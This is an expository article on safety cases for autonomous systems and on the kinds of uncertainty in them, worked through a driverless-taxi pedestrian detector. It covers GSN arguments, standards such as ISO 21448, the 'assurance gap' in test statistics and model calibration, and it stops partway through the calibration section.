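# Uncertainty in safety cases for autonomous systems

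## What a safety case is and whom it must convince

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways have written safety cases for decades, and developers of self-driving vehicles and other autonomous machines now write them too. The argument starts with a broad claim about safety, which is broken into smaller claims until each one rests on something a reader can inspect, such as a test report or an analysis of what happens when a part fails. When the argument concerns a property other than safety, engineers call it an assurance case.

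The older way to regulate dangerous work is a rulebook. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) gives the example of a British rule from 1965 that nobody could use a power press after setting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. A safety case regime instead sets a goal and leaves the operator to show how it has met it. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reviewed six UK industries and found that regulators had moved towards goals over about twenty years. Critics of rulebooks had complained that operators could comply without understanding their risks, and that fixed rules held back industries with fast-changing technology. The second complaint applies fairly strongly to driverless cars, because nobody yet knows which rules would make one safe.

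The nuclear industry was the first to use safety cases. Under the Nuclear Installations Act of 1965, as Wilkinson recounts, a British nuclear plant needs a licence, and one standard licence condition requires an adequate safety case. Other industries adopted the idea after accidents. An explosion at a plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, and a disaster followed at Seveso in Italy two years later. A European directive then led to British rules, in force from 1984, that required manufacturers to report on their own major hazards. The offshore oil industry followed after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first, as Thompson and Taylor recall in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (2018), was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation.

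Cullen thought that a safety case should primarily assure the operator that its own approach has been thorough, with the regulator as a secondary audience. Sujan and colleagues endorse this view. Wilkinson, an Australian offshore-safety official, also thought that the main benefit came from preparing the case. While writing its case, one platform operator discovered that long stretches of pressure-relief pipe had no emergency shutdown valves, and spent about £6 million on changes.

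Independent assessors then examine and challenge the argument, and the regulator decides whether operation may go ahead. In the offshore regime that Wilkinson describes, the case becomes binding once the regulator accepts it, and an operator who departs from it commits an offence. Inspectors still have to visit the installations. Wilkinson reports that some well-run installations had poor safety cases, and that some poor installations had safety cases that made conditions look better than they were.

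Safety cases are usually confidential, so the public seldom gets to read them. An exception is *SMIRK*, in which Socha, Borg and Henriksson published a complete safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a simulator. But a person crossing the road in front of a driverless taxi must normally rely on the judgement of people who have read its safety case. That is uncomfortable because Sujan and colleagues also report criticism that safety cases have at times encouraged a tick-box approach and contributed to accidents.

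### A small argument for a driverless taxi

Many engineers draw their safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram notation from the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British body, now maintains GSN, and its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six core elements. A goal is a claim, and a strategy explains how smaller goals support a larger one. A solution refers to an item of evidence. Context sets the scope of a claim, an assumption is a statement deliberately left unsupported, and a justification gives the reason for a choice.

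Suppose a company wants to run a driverless taxi in a British city. A camera feeds images to a neural network, a program that learns its task from labelled examples, and the network has to find pedestrians at crossings. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) derives requirements for such a detector. The fragment below uses the paper's figures, but the braking branch and the items of evidence are invented to complete it.

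| Label | Element | Statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| G1 | Goal | The taxi stops at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. |
| C1 | Context for G1 | The taxi drives itself on urban roads in the UK, in daylight, in variable weather, at up to 60 km/h. |
| A1 | Assumption for G1 | Pedestrians cross the road only at crossings. |
| S1 | Strategy under G1 | Argue separately about seeing the pedestrian and about stopping. |
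| G2 | Goal under S1 | From 50 metres away, the detector finds pedestrians on or within one metre of the crossing, misses each in no more than one frame in five, and places each within 50 cm of the true position. |
| J1 | Justification for G2 | The taxi needs about 50 metres to stop comfortably from 60 km/h. |
| G3 | Goal under S1 | After a correct detection at 50 metres, the taxi stops before the crossing. |
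| Sn1 | Solution for G2 | Results of testing the detector on labelled video of UK crossings. |
| Sn2 | Solution for G3 | Results of braking trials on dry and damp roads. |

In a diagram, one kind of arrow would run from G1 through S1 to G2 and G3, and from each of these to its evidence. Another kind would attach C1, A1 and J1. The support arrows are assertions too. Whoever draws them asserts that G2 and G3 together are enough to establish G1, and that Sn1 is enough to establish G2. SCSC says explicitly that using GSN does not make any of these assertions true.

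The notation does give reviewers specific claims to challenge. In J1, for example, Gauerhof and colleagues assume that comfortable braking on a damp road reduces speed by about 20 km/h each second, and conclude that a car needs around 50 metres to stop from 60 km/h. At that rate the car stops in three seconds but covers only about 25 metres. It would cover 50 metres in that time if it didn't slow down. The error, if it is one, is on the safe side, since the extra distance gives the system about a second and a half to react. A reviewer would still want to know whether the margin was intended.

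Assumption A1 is more serious, because people do step off the pavement between crossings. Gauerhof and colleagues adopted it to keep their scenario concrete. A company operating real taxis would need another branch of argument to cover pedestrians elsewhere on the road.

C1 describes part of the taxi's operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is designed to operate. A narrow ODD makes the argument easier, because the company need not show that the detector works in conditions it excludes, such as snow and darkness. But the company must then show that the taxi will notice when it is about to leave the ODD and will do something safe, without a driver to take over. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) uses the broader term "operational domain model" to include other machines, and points out how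 much safety depends on the setting. The Docklands Light Railway in London, for example, has run autonomously for years with a good safety record, but barriers keep people off its tracks and signals control the traffic.

G1 is only one part of the larger claim that the taxi is acceptably safe, and that claim means little without an acceptance criterion, the level of risk that the system must be shown not to exceed. British safety case regimes require operators to reduce risk as low as is reasonably practicable, which takes cost into account. For a taxi, the criterion might be a maximum number of injuries per million kilometres. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, assume that the criterion has already been set. They explain that setting it is hard because people may judge a risk from a machine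 differently from the same risk from a human operator, and because autonomy brings new risks along with its benefits. A direct comparison with human drivers may therefore not be enough to set the criterion. The fragment above also doesn't show how many injuries would result from missing one frame in five.

### Hazards without faults

Car makers have long had a standard, ISO 26262, for hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic parts. But a driverless car can be dangerous even when every part is working. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise because the specification falls short of what safe driving requires or the implementation performs less well than it should.

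The taxi could have both problems. If the company relies on A1 and specifies nothing about pedestrians away from crossings, the specification is insufficient. The detector's performance is insufficient if it overlooks a pedestrian with a large umbrella in low sun. The umbrella and the sun are a triggering condition, a circumstance in the environment that turns a hidden weakness of the system into hazardous behaviour. *Automotive Industry Insights*, from the vehicle standards association ASAM, describes how engineers search for such conditions by working through use cases within the ODD, and then improve the design and test the vehicle in scenarios. The search has no natural end, because nobody has a list of everything that can happen on a street. In July 2026, ISO's revision of the standard was at the working-draft stage.

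Three other documents matter for autonomous systems. UL 4600, published by the American standards organisation Underwriters Laboratories, requires the developer of an autonomous product to make a safety case. McDermid and colleagues describe it as intended for use across sectors. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, addresses AI components in road vehicles. SACE, the York guidance, gives developers reusable argument patterns in GSN and an eight-stage process that runs from defining the operating context to verifying the finished system. It covers work before deployment and leaves managing safety in operation to other guidance.

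### The 4+1 principles and learned components

Safety standards differ in vocabulary and detail but share core principles. In *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, Hawkins, Habli and Kelly list four, plus one they number "4+1" because it applies to all the others. Learned components make all five harder to satisfy. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) identify gaps that developers would have to close before autonomous AI systems could match the integrity of conventional safety-critical systems, and look for their causes in the uncertainty of the assurance argument.

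Principle 1 is that developers must define safety requirements for the software's contribution to hazards. In some infusion pumps, the software registered a single keystroke as several, so a dose rate of 10 millilitres an hour could become 100. Engineers who know about that failure can write a requirement against it. Writing down what a pedestrian looks like is much harder, which is largely why the company trains a network. McDermid and colleagues consider it characteristic of autonomous systems that developers can define the objectives only partially or implicitly. A human driver fills in the missing detail while driving, but the taxi's developers have to settle it in advance or leave it to the training data.

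Under Principle 2, engineers must preserve the intent of a safety requirement as they break it down into detail. That intent was lost in the software of an Airbus A320 that crashed at Warsaw in 1993. The software was meant to keep the spoilers and thrust reversers from deploying in the air. In simplified terms, it treated the aircraft as on the ground if each main landing gear carried more than 12 tons or, for the spoilers alone, if the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. The aircraft touched down banked to one side on a very wet runway and met neither condition. The software did what its specification required, but the aircraft ran off the runway and two people died.

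With a learned component, much of the detail concerns data. Gauerhof and colleagues require training images with a "sufficient range" of environmental factors, of pedestrians and of partly hidden figures. The instruction "stop if a pedestrian is crossing" does not determine how many partly hidden figures are sufficient, and the same researchers remark that engineers rarely trace data requirements back to vehicle safety in a way they can justify. Numerical limits can have the same problem. The limit of one missed frame in five is justified on the grounds that the next component ignores single-frame changes. But the camera takes 30 images a second, so if a tester reads the limit as an average over one second, six misses in a row would pass. The pedestrian would then go undetected for a fifth of a second, and the next component's ability to ignore single-frame changes does not justify a gap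 that long.

Principle 3 is that the software must satisfy its safety requirements. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999, probably because a software error shut down the descent engines too early. Testers had not adequately checked how the software handled brief false signals from the touchdown sensors. Engineers can reduce such risks in conventional software by combining tests with expert review and mathematical proof. Proof is less useful for the taxi's detector because there is no complete specification of "pedestrian" to prove it against. The safety case must therefore rely mostly on testing, and the test images are only a sample. If they come from a camera with a different lens from the taxi's, a good score in Sn1 is weaker evidence about the taxi than it appears.

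Meeting every requirement is still not enough, because a design can have side effects that no requirement anticipated. Under Principle 4, developers should therefore identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour of the software itself. On a Boeing 777 flying from Perth in 2005, a navigation unit began to use an accelerometer that had failed four years earlier. The software had ignored the accelerometer at first, but after a restart it no longer treated it as faulty, and the unit went back to using it when the backup also failed. Investigators could trace this to a design decision, but in a neural network there may be no such decision to find. Gauerhof and colleagues warn that complex models can rely too heavily on particular image features when the training data varies too little. For instance, a detector might come to depend on the painted stripes of a crossing, and nobody could see that by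 reading its code.

The last principle, 4+1, is that developers should establish the other four with confidence proportionate to the software's contribution to risk. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station, a hard-wired protection system backs up the computerised one. Hawkins and colleagues explain that the two fail independently enough for engineers to have accepted less evidence for the computer. The Boeing 777's primary flight computer had no such backup, so its makers used triple redundancy and supported it with extensive evidence, including mathematical proofs. A detector in a driverless taxi is more like the flight computer, so it needs the strongest evidence, even though such evidence is hardest to get for this kind of component. Adding a second sensor would reduce the evidence needed only if it failed independently, and heavy rain can degrade a camera and a laser scanner at the same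 time.

Anyone who reads the taxi's safety case, whether developer, regulator or worried pedestrian, therefore has to ask how the taxi will behave, including on streets and in weather unlike any in the tests. They also have to ask how far to trust the argument: whether A1 is true, whether the video in Sn1 looks like the city, and whether G2 and G3 are enough to establish G1. A good answer to one question does not guarantee a good answer to the other, because a taxi may drive safely even if the argument for its safety is poor, and years without an accident would not correct the argument's reasoning.

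## The kinds of uncertainty and how to tell them apart

Engineers have borrowed much of their vocabulary for uncertainty from economics, philosophy and environmental policy, and the borrowed terms are not always consistent. *Defining Uncertainty* (Walker, Harremoës and colleagues, 2003), written for analysts who use computer models to advise governments, gives a useful general definition of uncertainty as any departure from the unattainable ideal of complete, deterministic knowledge of a system. Under this definition, new information can increase uncertainty by showing that a process is more complicated than anyone had thought. For example, a taxi company that discovers its detector misses people in low sun may well become less sure that the taxi is safe.

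### Chance, missing knowledge and missing concepts

*System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty and defines each in relation to a model. A model here is any simplified representation of a system, such as a set of equations or a diagram of possible failures.

Aleatory uncertainty is the randomness in a probabilistic model, and more data will not reduce it as long as the model stays the same. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the examples of a pedestrian suddenly appearing in the lane and a brake failing. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in knowledge that the developer is aware of, and better evidence can reduce it. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) gives the example of an autonomous car whose mass is known only to lie between 950 and 1,050 kg. Weighing the car would resolve this uncertainty.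 Ontological uncertainty, also called "unknown unknowns", is complete ignorance of something relevant because the model leaves it out.

Gansch and Adee illustrate all three kinds of uncertainty with a universe of two planets. An observer who records the planets' positions many times learns how often each planet is in each region of space, but not where it will be at a given instant, which is aleatory uncertainty. The recorded frequencies also differ a little from the true ones, and this epistemic uncertainty shrinks with more observations. Ontological uncertainty is revealed when the planets start to move in a way that contradicts the observer's model, because of a third planet that nobody had considered.

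Their other example is closer to driving. A camera system has categories for cars and pedestrians only. Gansch and Adee suppose that 60% of the objects it meets are cars, 30% are pedestrians and 10% are something else, and they treat these proportions as the aleatory part. The system classifies 90% of pedestrians correctly, and for a further 5% the developers cannot say whether the output would be "car" or "pedestrian". The true success rate could therefore be anywhere from 90% to 95%, and testing would narrow that range. The 10% of other objects represent ontological uncertainty. The system reports nothing at all for 70% of them, so about 7 in every 100 objects on the road would be real things that it overlooks. (The figures for these objects add up to only 90%, apparently through a slip.)

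The 10% can only be a guess at how incomplete the list of categories is, since nobody can count objects that nobody has thought of. But writing it down helps the developers choose a remedy. More tests with cars and pedestrians would narrow the 90% to 95% range but do nothing about the other objects. The developers have to study the roads more thoroughly and extend the system's categories to deal with those. Gansch and Adee admit that the boundary between epistemic and ontological uncertainty is blurred. Their rule of thumb is that epistemic uncertainty concerns how accurate a model is, and ontological uncertainty concerns whether it is correct.

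The terms can mislead anyone who reads across disciplines. Walker and colleagues report that some writers use "ontological" for inherent variability, which Gansch and Adee would call aleatory. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) list terms for ideas close to unknown unknowns, including "unforeseen contingencies" in economics and "bolts from the blue" in management theory.

Economists have used a related distinction since 1921, when Frank Knight described three situations in which people make decisions. As Burton and Herd (2023) summarise them in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, a decision maker under certainty knows the consequences of every option, one under risk knows the possible futures and their probabilities, and one under uncertainty knows the possible futures but not their probabilities. Burton and Herd think that safety assurance should aim for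 decisions under risk where certainty is unattainable, and should avoid decisions under uncertainty. For example, a regulator would like to know the taxi's rate of injury before approving it. None of Knight's three situations covers a future that nobody has imagined, so his "uncertainty" is milder than ontological uncertainty.

Some theorists reject Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. *De Finetti on Uncertainty* explains that the distinction disappears on the subjectivist view of probability, associated with Bruno de Finetti, Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage. If a probability is a person's degree of belief, an engineer can assign one to anything, including the chance of meeting an unknown object. That may be right as a theory of belief, but a regulator who receives such a number still has to ask what it is based on, and an engineer's hunch is a weaker basis than ten thousand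 tests. John Maynard Keynes's view suits safety cases better. As Dow (2019) describes it in *Risk and uncertainty*, Keynes treated quantifiable risk as the special case and uncertainty as a matter of degree.

Uncertainties can also usefully be grouped by where they come from. Burton and Herd adapt a 1995 taxonomy by B. E. Lovell, which names three sources of uncertainty: the world, the evidence about it, and the decision-maker. For a machine, they rename these the environment, the observations and the technical system. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, give examples of all three. City traffic contains conditions that no designer foresaw. Lens flare distorts camera images, and manhole covers cause false radar reflections. Learned perception functions rarely give precise results. Rueß and Burton also point out that developers often use machine learning to deal with noisy and incomplete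 inputs, which adds another uncertainty. Uncertainties from the same source can differ in whether they are aleatory, epistemic or ontological. Random camera noise and an undiscovered fault in the lens both affect the observations, but a developer could find and remove only the fault.

### The taxi and the argument about the taxi

All three of Lovell's sources affect what the taxi does on the street. Runtime uncertainty is lack of knowledge about how the system will behave in use, in a varied, changing environment. The taxi can detect some of this uncertainty while driving, for instance when a monitor flags an image unlike those in the training data.

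Burton and Herd define assurance uncertainty as a lack of knowledge, and therefore of confidence, about whether the safety case's argument is complete and valid. It includes doubts about the evidence and the reasoning, about whether the top claim is the right one to make, and about whether the argument will remain valid over time. They regard it as a form of observation uncertainty because developers learn about the taxi through imperfect observations, namely tests and analyses.

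*What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) restates assurance uncertainty as a residual risk. This is convenient because developers must already show that the residual risk is acceptable, but it blurs the difference between how risky an autonomous taxi is and how much its developers can show about that risk.

Burton and Herd's mathematics shows how the two kinds of uncertainty are connected. Let *i* be an input to the taxi's detector, such as a camera image, and let *M*(*i*) be the detector's output. *A*(*i*) means that the input satisfies the safety case's assumptions about the ODD and the rest of the system. *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*)) means that the output meets the safety guarantee, for example that it places a pedestrian within 50 cm of the true position. Ideally, the guarantee would hold every time the assumptions do:

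for every input *i*: if *A*(*i*), then *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*))

No realistic detector achieves this, so the developers aim for a sufficiently high probability instead:

(total probability of inputs for which *A* and *G* hold) ÷ (total probability of inputs for which *A* holds) ≥ *AC*

Each probability is the chance that the system meets a given input in the ODD. *AC* is the acceptance criterion, written here as a minimum probability of success, so a tolerable failure rate of one in a thousand gives *AC* = 0.999.

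Nobody can calculate the left-hand side for a city street, because nobody knows how probable each input is. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, uses nearly the same equations and explains what developers do instead. They take a sample of inputs and estimate a failure rate, λ:

λ = (number of samples for which *A* holds and *G* fails) ÷ (number of samples for which *A* holds)

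If 1 − λ is at least *AC*, they infer that the real system meets the criterion. The count gives every sample the same weight, as if all inputs were equally likely.

Suppose, for example, that the company tests 10,000 encounters with pedestrians, 9,900 in ordinary light and 100 in low sun. The detector misses two pedestrians in ordinary light and four in low sun. Then λ is 6 in 10,000, or 0.0006, and the detector passes comfortably. But if low sun accounts for 5% of encounters in the city, and the detector performs in each kind of light as it did in the tests, the failure rate in operation is about 0.0022, more than twice the tolerable rate. Running ten times as many tests with the same mix of light would not help, because λ would still be near 0.0006.

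Burton and Herd call the difference between the estimated rate and the rate in operation the "assurance gap". Developers do not know how large it is. One cause is the wrong mix of samples. Another is that developers often cannot directly observe whether *G* holds, so they measure other properties that they hope correlate with safety, such as how well the detector performs under sensor noise.

The formula also leaves out every input for which *A* is false. Under assumption A1, for instance, missing a pedestrian who steps out between two parked cars does not count as a failure, even though the harm to the pedestrian is the same. Burton says developers need a separate argument that the assumptions are valid and stay valid in operation. Burton and Herd suggest also testing the detector on inputs that violate the assumptions.

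### Where numbers stop being meaningful

Statistics can deal with part of the assurance gap. To separate that part from the rest, Burton and Herd use the first four levels of a hierarchy from the economist Sheila Dow's *Uncertainty about Uncertainty* (2012). The following table applies these levels to the taxi.

| Level | What is uncertain | Example | How to express it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
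| 1 | Events in a random world | How tyre grip varies along a wet street | A variance |
| 2 | How strongly the evidence supports a claim | The detector's miss rate in low sun, estimated from 100 encounters | A probability or a confidence interval |
| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete and relevant | Whether the test video resembles the city | Perhaps a subjective probability |
| 4 | How the system and its surroundings work | What counts as a pedestrian, and what else might be on the road | A ranking or a reasoned judgement |

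At levels 1 and 2, numbers have their ordinary statistical meaning. For example, four misses in 100 low-sun encounters give a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 10% for the miss rate. At level 3 an engineer can still give a number, but it expresses a judgement about the evidence. Burton and Herd conclude that reliable quantitative statements are no longer possible at level 4.

The numbers at the lower levels depend on the answers at the higher ones. The interval from 1% to 10% is meaningful only if the 100 encounters resemble low sun in the city. Walker and colleagues argue more generally that focusing on statistical uncertainty assumes that the model is reasonably good and that the data represent the circumstances in which people will use it. If either assumption is false, a narrower interval makes a wrong answer look more precise.

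Burton and Herd combine the levels with a scale from *Types of uncertainty* (Bradley and Drechsler, 2013) for severity, or how hard a judgement is to make. Under certainty, the decision maker has full knowledge of the relevant system. Under mild uncertainty, they have enough information for a precise judgement, such as a well-founded probability, and under severe uncertainty, they have only enough for a partial or imprecise one. Under ignorance, they don't have enough for any judgement. Severity can differ within a level. For example, a miss rate estimated from three encounters and one estimated from three million are both at level 2, but the first is far more uncertain.

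Burton and Herd hold that an argument deserves high confidence if its assertions carry only mild uncertainty at all four levels. This standard is hard to apply at level 4. Mild uncertainty permits a precise judgement, but they say that reliable numbers are no longer available at that level. An expert might still judge precisely, without a number, that a fenced-off depot contains only taxis and trained staff, but it is difficult to see how anyone could judge the contents of a city centre as precisely.

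Turning the deeper doubts into ordinary probabilities does not remove the problem. Bradley and Drechsler discuss "state space uncertainty", in which a person does not know how to list all the possibilities. They conclude that this and other kinds of doubt can be restated as uncertainty about the facts only by making the uncertainty more severe. The company can replace "our list of objects may be incomplete" with "there is some probability that the next object is not on our list", but that probability will be very rough. Critics can then ask how uncertain it is, and so on without end. Burton and Herd, citing Williamson's *How Uncertain Do We Need to Be?* (2014), call this the "uncertainty escalator". In practice, the people who write a safety case have to stop somewhere, usually at expert judgement.

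### Four cases

Braking on a wet road is the easiest case to put into numbers. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, work through a calculation for a structure that fails if the load on it exceeds its strength. The same formula works for the taxi, with strength replaced by the distance at which the detector finds a pedestrian, and load by the distance the taxi needs to stop. Suppose, using their figures, that the first distance averages 50 metres with a standard deviation of 10, and the second averages 20 metres with a standard deviation of 4. If both follow normal distributions and are independent, the probability that the taxi stops too late is:

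Φ(−(50 − 20) ÷ √(10² + 4²)) ≈ 0.0027

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The 0.27% reflects only aleatory uncertainty, because the calculation treats the averages and standard deviations as known. The company has estimated them from a limited number of trials. If the standard deviation of the detection distance is 12 metres instead of 10, the probability more than triples, to about 0.9%. More trials would narrow this epistemic uncertainty, but the grip of a wet road would still vary from street to street.

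The assumption that the two distances are independent is more troublesome. Heavy rain can make the detector find people later and make the taxi take longer to stop, so late detection and long stopping distances will tend to occur together. The true probability of stopping too late is then higher than the formula gives. This is a level 4 uncertainty, about how the system works, and repeating the dry-weather trials would not reveal the link between the distances.

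Suppose an overturned lorry lies across the road, and the training data contain only upright lorries. The detector has no category for an overturned lorry and may report nothing. This is ontological uncertainty for the detector. But once a developer has written "overturned lorry" on a list, the developers can collect or simulate suitable images and measure how the detector performs. So whether something is an unknown unknown depends on whose knowledge is in question. Burton and Herd say that the system cannot manage this kind of uncertainty by itself, and that someone with outside knowledge has to resolve it.

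If the test images come from the same collection as the training images, the lorry is missing from both. The detector's runtime behaviour is then uncertain and the test score does not reflect this, so assurance uncertainty is high as well. Burton (2023), in a seminar also called *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning*, suggested avoiding part of the problem in pedestrian detection by requiring the system to detect every obstacle, human or not. The developers would no longer need a complete list of categories, but they would still have to show that the system detects obstacles unlike any it was trained on.

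Mislabelled test images, by contrast, don't affect how the taxi drives as long as the training labels are correct, so they cause only assurance uncertainty. Suppose that in the test of 10,000 encounters, the labellers overlooked ten more pedestrians in deep shadow, and so did the detector. The test would count those images as correctly empty. With the right labels, the six misses would become sixteen, and the detector would fail the limit of one in a thousand that it had seemed to pass. The company could discover the error by having other people relabel some of the images, so the uncertainty is epistemic. Testing on ten times as many images from the same labellers would only repeat the error. Burton and Herd warn that unconscious bias can concentrate labelling errors in particular classes of input, in which case an overall error rate would not show who is most at risk.

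For the last case, suppose that a delivery firm starts using a new kind of low, three-wheeled cargo vehicle two years after the regulator has approved the taxi. The testers made no mistake, because the vehicle did not exist when they ran the tests. Rueß and Burton observe that operational domains shift over time, and they call the resulting gaps in a specification ontological uncertainty. Walker and colleagues would classify the case as inherent variability, since they list "technological surprise" as a source of it. On either view, more testing before approval would have helped little. The taxi company has to notice the new vehicle on the road, and the safety case gets weaker until it does. An assumption in *A* may have become false, and the probabilities of meeting different inputs have changed, so an argument that was sound at approval may no longer be sound.

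### The dependence on the model

A serious objection to the distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty is that it depends on the chosen model. Li and colleagues treat aleatory uncertainty as a property of the structure and epistemic uncertainty as belonging to the observer. But in Gansch and Adee's example, one model gives only probable positions for two planets, while another has them follow Newton's laws exactly. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes the same point with a coin toss. People normally treat the toss as pure chance, but someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance, so uncertainty that had looked aleatory would turn out to be epistemic.

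*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) separates uncertainty that is irreducible only within a chosen model from uncertainty that is built into the underlying theory, as in quantum physics. Almost all the uncertainty that matters to an autonomous taxi is of the first kind. For example, a model that uses a single distribution for all wet roads treats their grip as random. If engineers fit a sensor that measures the water on the surface and add its readings to the model, much of that variation becomes predictable.

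Machine learning researchers have had the same difficulty measuring the two kinds separately. *Position* (2025) reports experiments in which estimates of aleatory uncertainty were about as good for recognising unfamiliar inputs as estimates of epistemic uncertainty, which are supposed to serve that purpose. It concludes that nobody can separate the two exactly. Developers should therefore be wary of a detector that outputs one number for each.

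Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, accept that whether an uncertainty is labelled aleatory or epistemic depends on the modeller, but still find the distinction useful. They call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. A developer can then tell from the label whether more evidence would help. *Rethinking Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) similarly proposes asking directly how far new data would reduce the uncertainty that bears on a decision.

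This reply works well for the wet road. After enough braking trials, the company will know the distribution of stopping distances about as well as it needs to, and it should then spend its money on the water sensor or make the taxi drive more slowly in the rain. The reply works less well for the overturned lorry. A developer who has never considered overturned lorries will see no way to reduce the uncertainty and no reason to look for one, and will probably attribute the remaining errors to chance.

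## Uncertainty about behaviour in a changing environment

The developers of a driverless taxi can specify only part of what they want it to do. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between intended and specified behaviour. For example, the taxi's safety case might require its detector to find pedestrians who are on a crossing or within one metre of it. A detector that reported a woman chatting to a friend at the kerb beside the crossing, but ignored a boy running towards it from five metres away, would meet that specification, although nobody intended this behaviour.

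Burton and McDermid attribute the gap to unpredictable surroundings, to the complexity of the system and its interactions with people and other machines, and to the transfer of decisions from people to a machine that lacks their understanding of context. The size of the gap depends on the task. Burton and McDermid expect a function that reads speed-limit signs and warns the driver to leave less uncertainty than one that recognises pedestrians in a city. They suggest that regulators could ask for an assessment of the task's difficulty before approving a system.

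Even with a perfect specification, the taxi would have weaknesses that appear only in certain circumstances. ISO 21448 distinguishes known triggering conditions from unknown ones. Developers can design around a known condition, such as low sun, or exclude it from the ODD. For unknown conditions, they have to argue that the taxi is unlikely enough to meet one. Burton and McDermid point out that the standard gives no guidance on how unlikely is enough, and they think some unknown conditions will inevitably remain in systems this complex. Combinations are especially hard to foresee. Twenty conditions, each present or absent, can combine in more than a million ways. A detector that copes with low sun and with wet roads may still fail when the sun reflects off a wet road.

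Burton and McDermid therefore want systems to cope with events that their developers foresaw (robustness) and to absorb events that they did not (resilience). A taxi that slows down whenever its camera and laser scanner disagree, whatever the reason, has some resilience.

The environment also changes after deployment, which engineers call drift. Sometimes only the mix of conditions changes. The taxi's detector does worse in low sun, and its failure rate is about 0.0022 when 5% of encounters happen in low sun. In a winter month when 10% do, the rate rises to about 0.0042, even though the taxi is the same. At other times new things appear on the road, or familiar things change meaning, as when a city repaints its cycle lanes in the colour it once used for parking bays. The taxis can cause drift themselves, because people who learn that the taxis always stop may begin to step out in front of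 them.

### Describing the operating conditions

An ODD can be a single sentence, like C1 in the taxi's safety case. The 2023 standard ISO 34503 instead gives developers a common set of headings: scenery (such as types of road and junction), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic). A regulator can then compare two companies' ODDs, and software can check whether a recorded journey stayed within an ODD. But an entry that permits moderate rain does not show how often it rains or how many more pedestrians the detector misses in the rain.

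A Bayesian network can add both. It is a diagram of linked variables, each with a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. Suppose that 10% of the taxi's encounters with pedestrians happen in rain, and that the detector misses 5% of pedestrians in rain and 1% in dry weather. The overall chance of a miss is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.014, or 1.4%. When a sensor reports rain, the chance of a miss rises to 5%. The calculation also works backwards. If the detector has missed someone, the chance that it was raining is 0.005 ÷ 0.014, or about 36%.

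*Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving* (2023) applies such a network to known triggering conditions and the limits of perception in a given scene. In the related *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023), experts propose the links, for example that heavy occlusion leads to more missed objects. The network then contains only variables the experts thought of, but finding the links automatically from data is also difficult.

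Links learned from data can also mislead because they may not be causal. The detector may miss more pedestrians when the windscreen wipers are on, because rain causes both, but switching the wipers off would not improve detection. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) argues that associations alone are not enough for a safety argument or for choosing safety measures. It uses the causal framework of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which distinguishes observing a variable from changing it.

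*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (2026) goes further by combining causal links, probabilities and strict logical rules in one model that a computer can check. The model represents the conditions, both in the surroundings and inside the system, under which the system can operate safely. For the taxi, it might contain a speed limit outside schools, the probability that a parked van hides a child, and the effect of heavy rain on both detection and braking. Including the effect of rain would have exposed the mistake of treating detection distance and stopping distance as independent.

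A formal model with no variable for an overturned lorry still omits it from every calculation. In a 2026 article, the University of York asked how anyone can know whether an AI system's internal model of the world is adequate for safety assurance. A formal model at least gives reviewers a list of variables to check for omissions, which a sentence like C1 does not.

### What a network's score means

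A model of the weather's average effect cannot show whether one particular detection is right. The obvious thing to use is the score that the network attaches to its output. A typical classifier computes a number *z* for each category and converts these numbers into scores that add up to one:

score for category *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ) ÷ (sum of exp(*z*ⱼ) over all categories *j*)

Suppose *z* is 4 for "pedestrian", 1 for "cyclist" and 0 for "lamp post". The pedestrian score is then 0.94, and doubling all three numbers raises it to 0.997. Doubling doesn't change which label ranks first, so doing it for every image would leave the network's accuracy unchanged. The score is therefore not a reliable estimate of the probability that the network is right. Training often makes it too high, because the usual method keeps rewarding a higher score for the correct label even when that label already ranks first.

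A network is calibrated if its scores match its success rate, so that 90% of detections with a score of 0.9 are correct:

P(correct, given a score of *p*) = *p*, for every *p*

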